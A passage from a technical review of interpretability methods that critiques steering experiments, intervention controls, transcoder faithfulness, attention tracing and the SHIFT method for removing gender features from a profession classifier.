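When the feature was added at a strength of 500, the model often began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. If the feature simply promoted disclaimers, they should have stayed common. The original label describes when the feature is active in ordinary text, but it doesn't predict the effect of strengthening it.

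The steered text was often poor, which makes the Qwen result less clear. At a steering strength of 500, only 12 of the 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

A similar feature in Gemma-2 2B gives better evidence. Steering it by −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. About 89% of these answers were free of obvious repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say the "we" replaced the disclaimer, but at least 61% of the answers must have contained both. The disclaimer label therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong. A broader label about how the model presents itself might fit both effects.

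A label can also fail to describe a feature's main effect on the output, as with some of Arad and colleagues' features. For example, one feature is active on the word "contact" and promotes that word most, but steering it makes the model write "lenses" over and over. The feature does affect the output, but mainly by promoting a word that often follows "contact".

No fixed word may be suitable as a label if the feature's effect depends on the prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Let $v_i$ be the change in context $i$, scaled to length 1. Their measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between different contexts:

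$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating it lowers the "apple" logit on one prompt and the "car" logit on another. If the two ablations change no logits in common, the cosine similarity between their effects is 0, even though the feature helps with copying both times. A researcher who measured only the "apple" logit would find an effect on the first prompt and none on the second, and might wrongly conclude that the feature only accompanies the answer.

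Hoang and colleagues studied 239 selections of features from three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, using tasks that depended on copying, applying rules from the prompt, or translating. Only three selections had effects in one consistent direction. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the categories. Among the features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data (about 0.2%) had effects in one consistent direction.

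These rates may be higher in late layers, where more features directly promote particular tokens. But for features in the middle of a model, a researcher should measure the effect on whichever answer is correct for each prompt. The researcher should also allow the label to describe a function, such as "copies the word that came next last time", instead of a concept.

### Controls for an intervention

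Almost any large enough intervention will affect the output, so one that changes the answer still needs to be compared with a control, such as an intervention along random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions to test three Qwen features, which they had labeled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting one of these features at a strength of 500 did not disrupt ordinary tasks. Subtracting all three at once caused some recipes and instructions to lose their content but keep their layout. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and filled its ingredient list with meaningless codes.

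The combined change is larger than a single one, so the researchers had to allow for its size. The three directions, each of length 1, have a sum of length 1.91. Subtracting all three at a strength of 500 therefore moves the residual stream by $500 \times 1.91 = 955$, about as far as subtracting one at a strength of 1,000. The table shows how often text with meaningless codes appeared after changes of roughly this size:

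| What the researchers subtracted | Completions | With codes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 72 | 7 | 9.7% |
| The philosophy feature alone | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
| A random direction (50 tried) | 2,400 | 6 | 0.25% |
| Three unrelated features together (5 sets tried) | 360 | 0 | 0% |

The random directions rule out the possibility that any change of this size would have the same effect, and the sets of unrelated features rule out the possibility that any three features would. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose these sets from features that are active on ordinary prompts and matched them to the original three for overlap and combined length.

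However, between 8 and 54% of the unrelated sets' completions broke down in other ways, such as repeating a word, compared with 4% for the original set. The original features therefore cause an unusual kind of damage, but not more damage. The evidence is also limited to seven completions, four of them from the recipe prompt.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for meaningful content, which is too strong. They subtracted a fixed amount of each feature's direction without checking how much of it was present, and a philosophy feature, for example, may not have been active on a soup recipe. To test necessity, they would need to set the features to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, much of the apparent joint effect seemed to come simply from making a larger subtraction. Subtracting three features caused breakdowns on 21% of ordinary tasks, compared with 12.5%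 for a single feature subtracted at a similar size, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Subtracting random directions at that size caused no breakdowns.

Features from outside the circuit are the more natural comparison for ablation, because a random direction has no activation to remove. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, ablated them together, and compared the result with 20 other sets. Each of these had the same number of features, with similar average activations and active about as often. The table shows accuracy on examples that the model had originally answered correctly:

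| Task | SAE | Features | Accuracy without them | Without matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Matching cue words to a label | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying an invented rule | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

The selected features mattered more than the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the difference was small in some. Both groups are active on most prompts, as features that represent a shared context would be, so activity alone can't explain the difference. The control also shows that a feature can be present on every prompt and still be causal. But the researchers ablated each set as a whole, so a few features could cause a set's entire effect while the others only accompany the answer.

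Testing a range of strengths can reveal effects that exist only at extreme values, but it requires a separate check that the text still makes sense. Another Qwen feature seemed to have a peak like the disclaimer feature's, but at the highest strength 89% of its outputs were nonsense or repeated words. Standard automated checks can miss less obvious problems. For example, they detected no breakdowns for the disclaimer feature at a strength of 500, although the vocabulary in its outputs was less than half as varied as normal.

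Held-out prompts test whether the effect depends on the wording the researcher used to find the feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated the disclaimer experiment on eight new prompts. The baseline disclaimer rate was lower than in the original experiment, at 23%, but it still fell to 8% at a strength of −500 and 2% at 500. This pattern is similar to the original one, so it doesn't depend on asking the model directly about its identity.

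Writing down predictions before the test prevents a researcher from choosing a measure or threshold that happens to give the desired result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set a rule in advance for deciding when steering switches a feature's effect from one coherent style to another. The rule found one candidate among 50 Qwen features, which they rejected on inspection. It also failed to detect the disclaimer feature, their own main example in Qwen, which shows that they did not adjust the rule to fit that example. These results don't show that such switches are rare, because much of Qwen's text had already become repetitive at the strengths where its style changed.

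### A five-stage procedure for causal claims

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a procedure that puts several of these tests in order:

1. State in advance what would count as success or failure.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Intervene to find out whether they have causal effects.
4. Repeat the tests on different prompts.
5. Measure how well the features work in an application, such as a monitor.

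The paper demonstrates the procedure on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The SAE has 1,024 features and takes the last token's activation at layer 9 as input. Munigety found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the answer and weakly active when the same name belonged to the giver. This contrast is better than comparing prompts with and without the name, because the name is present both times.

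Ablating one of these features lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The normal lead was about 3.7 logits, so each feature contributed to the answer but wasn't necessary for it.

The evidence for the paper's broader claim of redundancy is weaker. Ablating 15 features together lowered the average lead by only 0.38 and left the model correct on 98% of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But the ten main features belong to ten different names, out of 16 in the dataset, so at most one of them should matter on any prompt. If each lowers the lead by about 0.65 on one sixteenth of the prompts, ablating all ten should lower the average by $10 \times 0.65/16 = 0.41$. The measured fall was 0.39, which is what we would expect if the features did not interact. Testing for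 redundancy would require ablating several features that support the same name.

Munigety also reports that the most selective features had the smallest effects. Selectivity is the feature's average activation when its name is the answer divided by its average when the name is the giver's. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which is suggestive, but with ten points a correlation this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. It also depends heavily on two features with extreme ratios, and the rank correlation is only −0.41. A ratio can become huge because its denominator is close to zero, so we shouldn't expect selectivity to measure importance. The results are a good reason not to rank features by selectivity, but they don't show that selective features are generally less causal.

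The tests on new prompts are more informative. When Munigety changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to", the features remained almost as active as before. Their average effect on the answer fell from 0.89 to 0.42, although the model's overall lead fell by only 14%. A feature can therefore keep detecting a name while contributing much less to the answer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also gives an earlier average of 0.67 for the original prompts. The effect fell by 53% if the original average was 0.89, or by 37% if it was 0.67.

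The procedure sensibly treats extracted features as candidates and separates robust detection from robust causal effects. But the demonstration leaves out some of the most useful controls. Munigety reports no ablations of matched features from outside the selected group. One of the hypotheses stated in advance also allowed the features to be necessary, partly causal or not causal at all, so no result could have contradicted it.

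The final stage doesn't fill these gaps. Munigety uses assumed costs and error rates to estimate that using the features as a monitor would cut the cost of mistakes by 99%. But the detection test compares prompts where a name is the answer with prompts where that name doesn't appear. Telling these apart is much easier than noticing that the model has chosen the wrong one of two names.

Each feature's label also needs a separate test. In these prompts, the indirect object is always the right answer, so a feature labeled "Mary is the indirect object" might instead mean "say Mary". The prompt "John gave a drink to Mary. The person who gave the drink was" would help distinguish the two, because Mary is still the indirect object but the answer is now "John". If the feature is active and still supports "Mary", it may represent her role in the sentence and promote her name regardless of the question.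 If it is inactive, "say Mary" is the better label.

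## Checking that the circuit describes the model and not its replacement

A feature can have the right label and a real effect on the answer even if the graph around it describes steps the model doesn't perform. This can happen because the graph's edges come from the replacement model. That model's stored errors guarantee that it matches the original model on the prompt, even if its features represent the original's computation badly.

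A better question is whether the two models respond in the same way when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness.

### Same output, different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original model takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. Most of the training inputs are random, but one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, makes up 5% of the data. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns a feature for that one input, although the original model has no such feature. Reproducing the output number by number would take three active features, while memorizing the input takes only one, so the sparsity penalty favors memorizing.

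Suppose this feature has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and writes its activation to all three outputs. On the memorized input, the original model and the transcoder both return 1, 1, 1. If the third number drops to 0.9, the original returns 1, 1, 0.9, but the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because its feature's activation falls to 0.9. Adding back the reconstruction error from the memorized input doesn't help, because that error is zero.

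As a remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. For the three numbers here, the original's table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has 1s everywhere. The squared differences add up to 6 even though the outputs agree. Penalizing this difference removed the memorized feature from the toy transcoder but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah warns that training might lower the penalty without fixing the problem, by producing features that have large weights but are barely active. He also expects superposition to add noise to a real model's Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

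Real transcoders match the original's Jacobian imperfectly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested six of them on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the cosine similarity between their Jacobians and the original's was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than it was for a sparse selection of the model's own neurons.

### Matching outputs and matching responses

The simplest check is to run the replacement model without the stored errors and compare its most likely next token with the original's. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the replacement matched the 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. This was a hard test because they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement version of Qwen3-0.6B, but on prompts from the paper's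 own tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

The Qwen paper found no circuit of a certain kind in this model and concludes that poor transcoders can't be the reason. That doesn't follow, because a transcoder can reach the right token by a different route than the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that behavioral tests can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output in every test.

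Making the outputs match better doesn't necessarily improve the graph either. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al.) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to match the model's output. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the activations in later layers shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees between them. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. If the real and predicted shifts both have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a squared error of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which matches the measured error, so the predicted shift was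 roughly the right size.

The discrepancy grew with each further layer. The predicted direction drifted gradually, but the predicted size could become very wrong. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, a prediction three times too long would have an error of $1 + 9 - 4.8 = 5.2$, while predicting no change would have an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. After a change, the original model divides by the new size of the residual stream, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one.

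Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but were slightly less faithful in this test, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph. A graph is more reliable about a feature's effects in the next few layers than about its effects in much later layers.

### From Copenhagen to Denmark

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature. The Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) graph doesn't show.

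An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the Copenhagen signal starts at 1 and the Denmark signal at 0, and each layer adds the current value of each signal to the other. The Denmark signal then grows to 1, 2, 4 and 8 over four layers. A single Copenhagen feature in a CLT can reproduce this perfectly by writing 1, 1, 2 and 4 units of Denmark to the four layers. Now remove the Denmark signal just after layer 1:

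| After layer | Denmark signal normally | Original, after removal | CLT's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The CLT's prediction is right at layer 2 and gets worse in later layers, because in the original model the missing Denmark signal would also have strengthened Copenhagen. Nobody has shown that the real model depends on such an exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful here only to the extent that the real model does.

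Merging a repeated signal also has advantages. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. If a per-layer dictionary lacks a feature for one step of this amplification, the researcher can't trace the path further back, whereas a CLT needs only one feature for the whole chain.

The "6 + 9" features in Haiku's addition circuit may be another case of a transcoder changing the form of a computation. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show a lookup table of input combinations. Lindsey and colleagues point out that training rewards transcoders for preserving information, not geometry. But the lookup features aren't necessarily artifacts. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature that applies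 a threshold to a sum of its inputs can't detect a particular total in one step, so the model needs some intermediate step.

### Does training reward shortcuts?

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training also rewards CLTs for merging steps that are genuinely different. They built a two-layer model with four inputs, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each either 1 or −1. The model checks whether $w$ differs from $x$ and $y$ differs from $z$. The first layer has four neurons:

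$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w - x - 1), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - w - 1), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - z - 1), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - y - 1).$$

One neuron in each pair equals 1 if the two inputs differ, and both neurons equal 0 if the inputs match. The second layer has a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1)$, which equals 1 only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table that gave the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output, learned both steps.

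For the input 1, −1, 1, −1, $n_1$ and $n_3$ are both 1 and the answer is 1. If a researcher sets $n_1$ to zero, the original model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$ instead. The CLT's circuit computes the answer directly from the inputs, so its answer remains 1.

Training favors the shortcut because writing to extra layers adds very little to a feature's penalty. In Ameisen and colleagues' training method, a feature with activation $a$ adds a penalty proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$, where $W$ is all its decoder vectors concatenated and $c$ is a constant. Nine concatenated vectors of length 1 have a length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$. With $c$ and $a$ both equal to 1, the tanh term is $\tanh 3 = 0.995$ for a feature that writes to nine layers, compared with 0.76 for a feature that writes to one. For nine separate features that each write to one layer, the terms would add up to 6.9.

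A lookup table becomes impractical as the task grows. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the table would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ features just for the cases where every pair differs, and with 30 pairs it would need about a billion. But a dictionary with millions of features has room for many small tables, and only a few of their features are active on any one input.

### Evidence from language models

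If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features and contribute disproportionately to the output. In a CLT that Lange and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers of a CLT, whereas with per-layer transcoders they came fairly evenly from all layers.

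These patterns fit the theory, but legitimate merging of a repeated signal would produce them too. The patterns also vary between dictionaries. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B, the total number of active features is fixed, but the number in each layer can vary. Layer 16 had the most, with 14.4 per token, and the last layer had only 0.9. Layer 3 had 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the ease of writing to later layers.

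Lange and colleagues also compared graphs for a passage of the MIT software license, in which Gemma-2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, they found features for words about selling and for present-tense verbs. The verb features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Moderate negative steering changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license they had made up.

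The CLT's graph had no counterpart to the verb features. It connected "say sell" features mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply memorized the text. The per-layer transcoders' graph suggests that the model combines memory with general grammar. Steering shows that the verb features can control the form of the word, but not how much the model relies on them in the real license. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

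### Replies and proposed fixes

In a comment on an online version of the paper, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that this would be useful but replied that two procedures for multiplying numbers could agree on every input and still work differently. That difference would matter to someone who wants to change an intermediate step, as the example with $n_1$ shows.

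Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to add up the separate lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to nine layers counts as 9 instead of 3. Another commenter tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh function may be part of the reason, since with $c = 1$ it turns 9 into 1.000 and 3 into 0.995. With $c = 0.1$, the penalties would be 0.72 and 0.29.

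Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This rules out the longest shortcuts and takes much less computation, since an 80-layer model would need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of more than 3,000. But a feature could still skip a step within its range.

A third option is to require every layer to use the same number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT this way, and it left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% for their flexible version. The requirement reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't stop early features from writing to late layers. Their flexible version may even encourage this. It ranks features by activation times the length of the joined decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to more layers is more likely to be selected. They compared the designs on reconstruction and graph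 scores, neither of which measures whether a step is real or a shortcut.

The most direct test of a given circuit is to block the signal between two layers in the original model. The behavior should mostly persist if both layers only contribute to the same feature, but fail if the second layer uses the first layer's result to compute something new.

### When error nodes hide the explanation

Even a perfectly faithful set of features can't explain the parts of the model's activations that it fails to reconstruct. In the scrambled malware request, for example, the path back from the refusal features ended in error nodes, which represent those parts.

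Suppose a refusal feature receives 0.4 units of input from readable features and 3.6 from errors on the scrambled words. Removing those errors would show that they matter but not what they represent. They might represent the user's request for malware, or they might only represent strange spelling that triggers refusal. Testing a harmless request with the same kind of scrambling would help tell these apart.

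Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by this failure, because such text differs greatly from most of what the CLT was trained on. Errors also occur on ordinary text, where their largest CLT for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases errors are too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits.

### How the model chooses "(B) 1945"

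Frozen attention hides a different part of the computation, such as why the model attends to option B in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II.

Kamath and colleagues explain this by splitting up the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax. If the current position's vector is a sum of components $q_i$, and the vector at the position it might attend to is a sum of components $k_j$, then the score is

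$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)^{\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j k_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, k_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of components raises or lowers the score. The components are mostly SAE features, plus a constant bias and the reconstruction error.

The heads that carry "B" to the answer tend to attend to features for correct answers, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. For example, suppose a "correct answer" feature on 1945 adds 1 to the score through the bias and 2 through a multiple-choice feature, while the other two options score 0. Option B then receives $e^3/(e^3 + 2) = 91\%$ of the attention among the three. Without the "correct answer" feature, each option would receive a third. An experiment that removes the feature but freezes attention would leave B at 91%, so it would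 not measure this effect.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, which shifted the model's answer. They still couldn't fully explain how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

Knowing which head carries an edge can matter as much as knowing which features it connects. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red, the two graphs show similar inputs from the word "banana", but one group of heads carries them when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Increasing a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one where these heads read the color was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

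To identify the attention heads, Kamath and colleagues had to replace transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, because too many possible paths connect transcoder features several layers apart. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers give $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, paths. SAE features at each layer break these paths into single steps, but the edges then pass through the original MLPs and are no longer linear. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, so a researcher still has to find out why the model did not attend elsewhere.

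### Open tools for tracing attention

Replacing the attention layers as well is another way to make attention readable. He, Wang and colleagues introduced Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). It replaces a layer's attention heads with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia could build graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with both Lorsa and transcoder nodes. Clicking on a Lorsa node shows which pairs of features made it attend from one position to another.

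But more of the graph then describes a replacement. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the Lorsa and transcoder layers each explained more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they replaced. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it measures only reconstruction, and up to 40% of the variance in a layer's output could be unexplained.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model itself by training GPT-2 further so that it uses less attention. Explaining 90% of an edge's attribution then took about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions. The resulting circuit is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original GPT-2.

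Researchers can also study the original heads directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that explain attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides an interactive tool for investigating individual heads, which could help researchers check whether a head's role on one prompt is typical.

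### Would another dictionary give the same result?

If a feature belongs to the model, a dictionary trained from a different random starting point should contain a feature with the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. The results don't measure how often features carry over in a language model, but the same test could be used there.

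Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, which differed in the model, the layer or the number of features. The study matched features between SAEs by the similarity of their directions, ablated each feature and its match separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. If the changes on an image are $\delta$ and $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

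summed over images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

In 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting, the matched feature reproduced the original effect. No matched feature did so when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so these successes weren't due to chance.

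Similar directions aren't enough, because two features can point the same way but be active in different places. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. With $c = 0.99$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.12 if $\rho = 0.95$ but 0.42 if $\rho = 0.8$. Using this error to predict which pairs would pass gave the wrong result for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images, although Li added this rule after the main comparisons.

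The second SAE may split a concept between several features, so a failed match doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. A fairer test for a circuit would be to trace the same prompt with a second dictionary, group the features again, and compare the effects of ablating each whole group. If removing the "Texas" group has the same effect with both dictionaries, it matters less which features each group contains.

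### When to distrust a graph

Several signs suggest that a graph may be misleading on a particular prompt:

- **Errors on the important words.** A good average score can hide errors concentrated on the few words that determine the answer, so a researcher should check the inputs to each pinned feature.
- **An answer copied from the prompt.** If the main path just carries "Sally" or "B" forward, the explanation probably lies in why attention selected that token.
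- **A missing middle.** If nearly all the influence comes from the first layers, but ablating a middle layer's MLP changes the answer, the graph may have skipped a step.
- **Disagreement between dictionaries.** If per-layer transcoders show intermediate concepts that the CLT lacks, neither graph is reliable until an intervention on the original model favors one of them.
- **Failed predictions.** The graph is doubtful if changing a feature moves a later group in the wrong direction, or if the predicted effect disappears when attention is free to respond.

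## Removing an unwanted concept from a classifier

One reason to find the features behind a prediction is to remove those that shouldn't affect it. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They posted it in 2024, in the same paper as their circuits, and published it at ICLR in 2025. SHIFT tests whether isolating features is useful in practice, because its outcome is an accuracy score, which doesn't depend on how convincing the circuit looks.

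SHIFT addresses spurious signals, which predict the labels in the training data but are unrelated to the task. Most remedies need labeled examples in which the signal predicts the wrong label. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples exist.

### Professors, nurses and gender

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

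The classifier was a language model with a linear layer on top. It averaged the residual stream over a biography's tokens at one layer and applied logistic regression to the average. SHIFT then takes four steps:

1. Build a circuit for the classifier on the training set, scoring features by how much setting them to zero would change the classifier's loss.
2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
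3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same training set, using activations from the ablated model.

The circuit for Pythia-70M contained 67 features, out of more than 600,000 in the dictionaries. The researchers themselves judged the features, using the text examples and promoted tokens on Neuronpedia, and removed 55. For Gemma-2 2B, they removed 43 of 46. One of the Pythia features they removed is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". Many of the others they removed detect gendered pronouns or names. One Pythia feature they kept is active on "RN" and "nurse".

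### Accuracy on balanced data

The table gives results on the balanced test set, in percent. "Gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
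| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
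| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, and SHIFT with retraining nearly matches it on both models.

Because the four groups are the same size, the profession and gender columns also show which groups benefit. If $P$ and $G$ are the two percentages, average accuracy is $P + G - 50$ on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, and $P - G + 50$ on female professors and male nurses, who don't. The original Pythia classifier scores 99.3% on the first pair and 24.5% on the second. SHIFT with retraining raises accuracy on the second pair by about 67 points, to 91.1%, and lowers it on the first by about 4 points, to 95.1%.

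A gender score near 50 means that the predictions hardly depend on gender, though the model's activations may still contain it. Retraining is a demanding check because gender still predicts every label in the training set, so the new linear layer would benefit from any easily read gender signal. Even so, Pythia's gender score fell slightly, from 54.0 to 52.0.

On Gemma, SHIFT without retraining removed the dependence on gender but left profession accuracy at only 76.0%. Female professors and male nurses averaged 74.5%, and the worst group was at 50.0%, so one of these groups must have been at 50% and the other at about 99%. The ablated classifier therefore seems to have predicted one profession too often, whatever the person's gender. Ablation can easily leave a linear layer fitted to the old activations with its threshold in the wrong place, and retraining corrects that.

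### Skylines and a list of keywords

Marks and colleagues use "skyline" for a method that can use the balanced labels, which SHIFT cannot. The feature skyline removes as many features as SHIFT did, but chooses the ones that contribute most to predicting gender on balanced data. On Pythia, SHIFT's human judgment did as well as the skyline on profession and 13 points better on the worst group. On Gemma, the skyline did better by 5 to 7 points.

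The neuron skyline removes the same number of neurons, and on Gemma it made the classifier worse. The neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. The researchers couldn't select neurons by hand because almost none made sense to them. Outside raters, mostly machine-learning researchers, gave the most influential features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. As in the agreement circuits, though, these "neurons" weren't the MLP's internal activations, which Arora and colleagues found to work much better.

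Concept bottleneck probing is a stronger rival because it needs no dictionary. The researchers chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's representation of each word. They then trained a classifier on only those 20 similarities. On Gemma, this beat SHIFT without retraining by 14 points. Comparing it with retrained SHIFT is fairer, since both methods then fit a classifier after restricting its inputs, and retrained SHIFT scored higher by about 10 points on Pythia and 5 on Gemma. Choosing keywords also requires a person to know in advance what is relevant, whereas with SHIFT they have to recognize what is irrelevant when they see it.

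### A real cause that shouldn't count

Although gender is only correlated with the label in the training data, the gender features in the trained classifier help cause its output. Removing them therefore changes its predictions, whereas removing features that merely accompany an answer would change nothing.

Ablation can show that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should. Both the "née" feature and the "RN" feature affect the classifier's loss on the training set, and no experiment on that set could show which one to remove. If the task had been to predict gender, the training labels would not have changed, so the classifier and its circuit would have been identical. The researchers would then have kept "née" and removed "RN".

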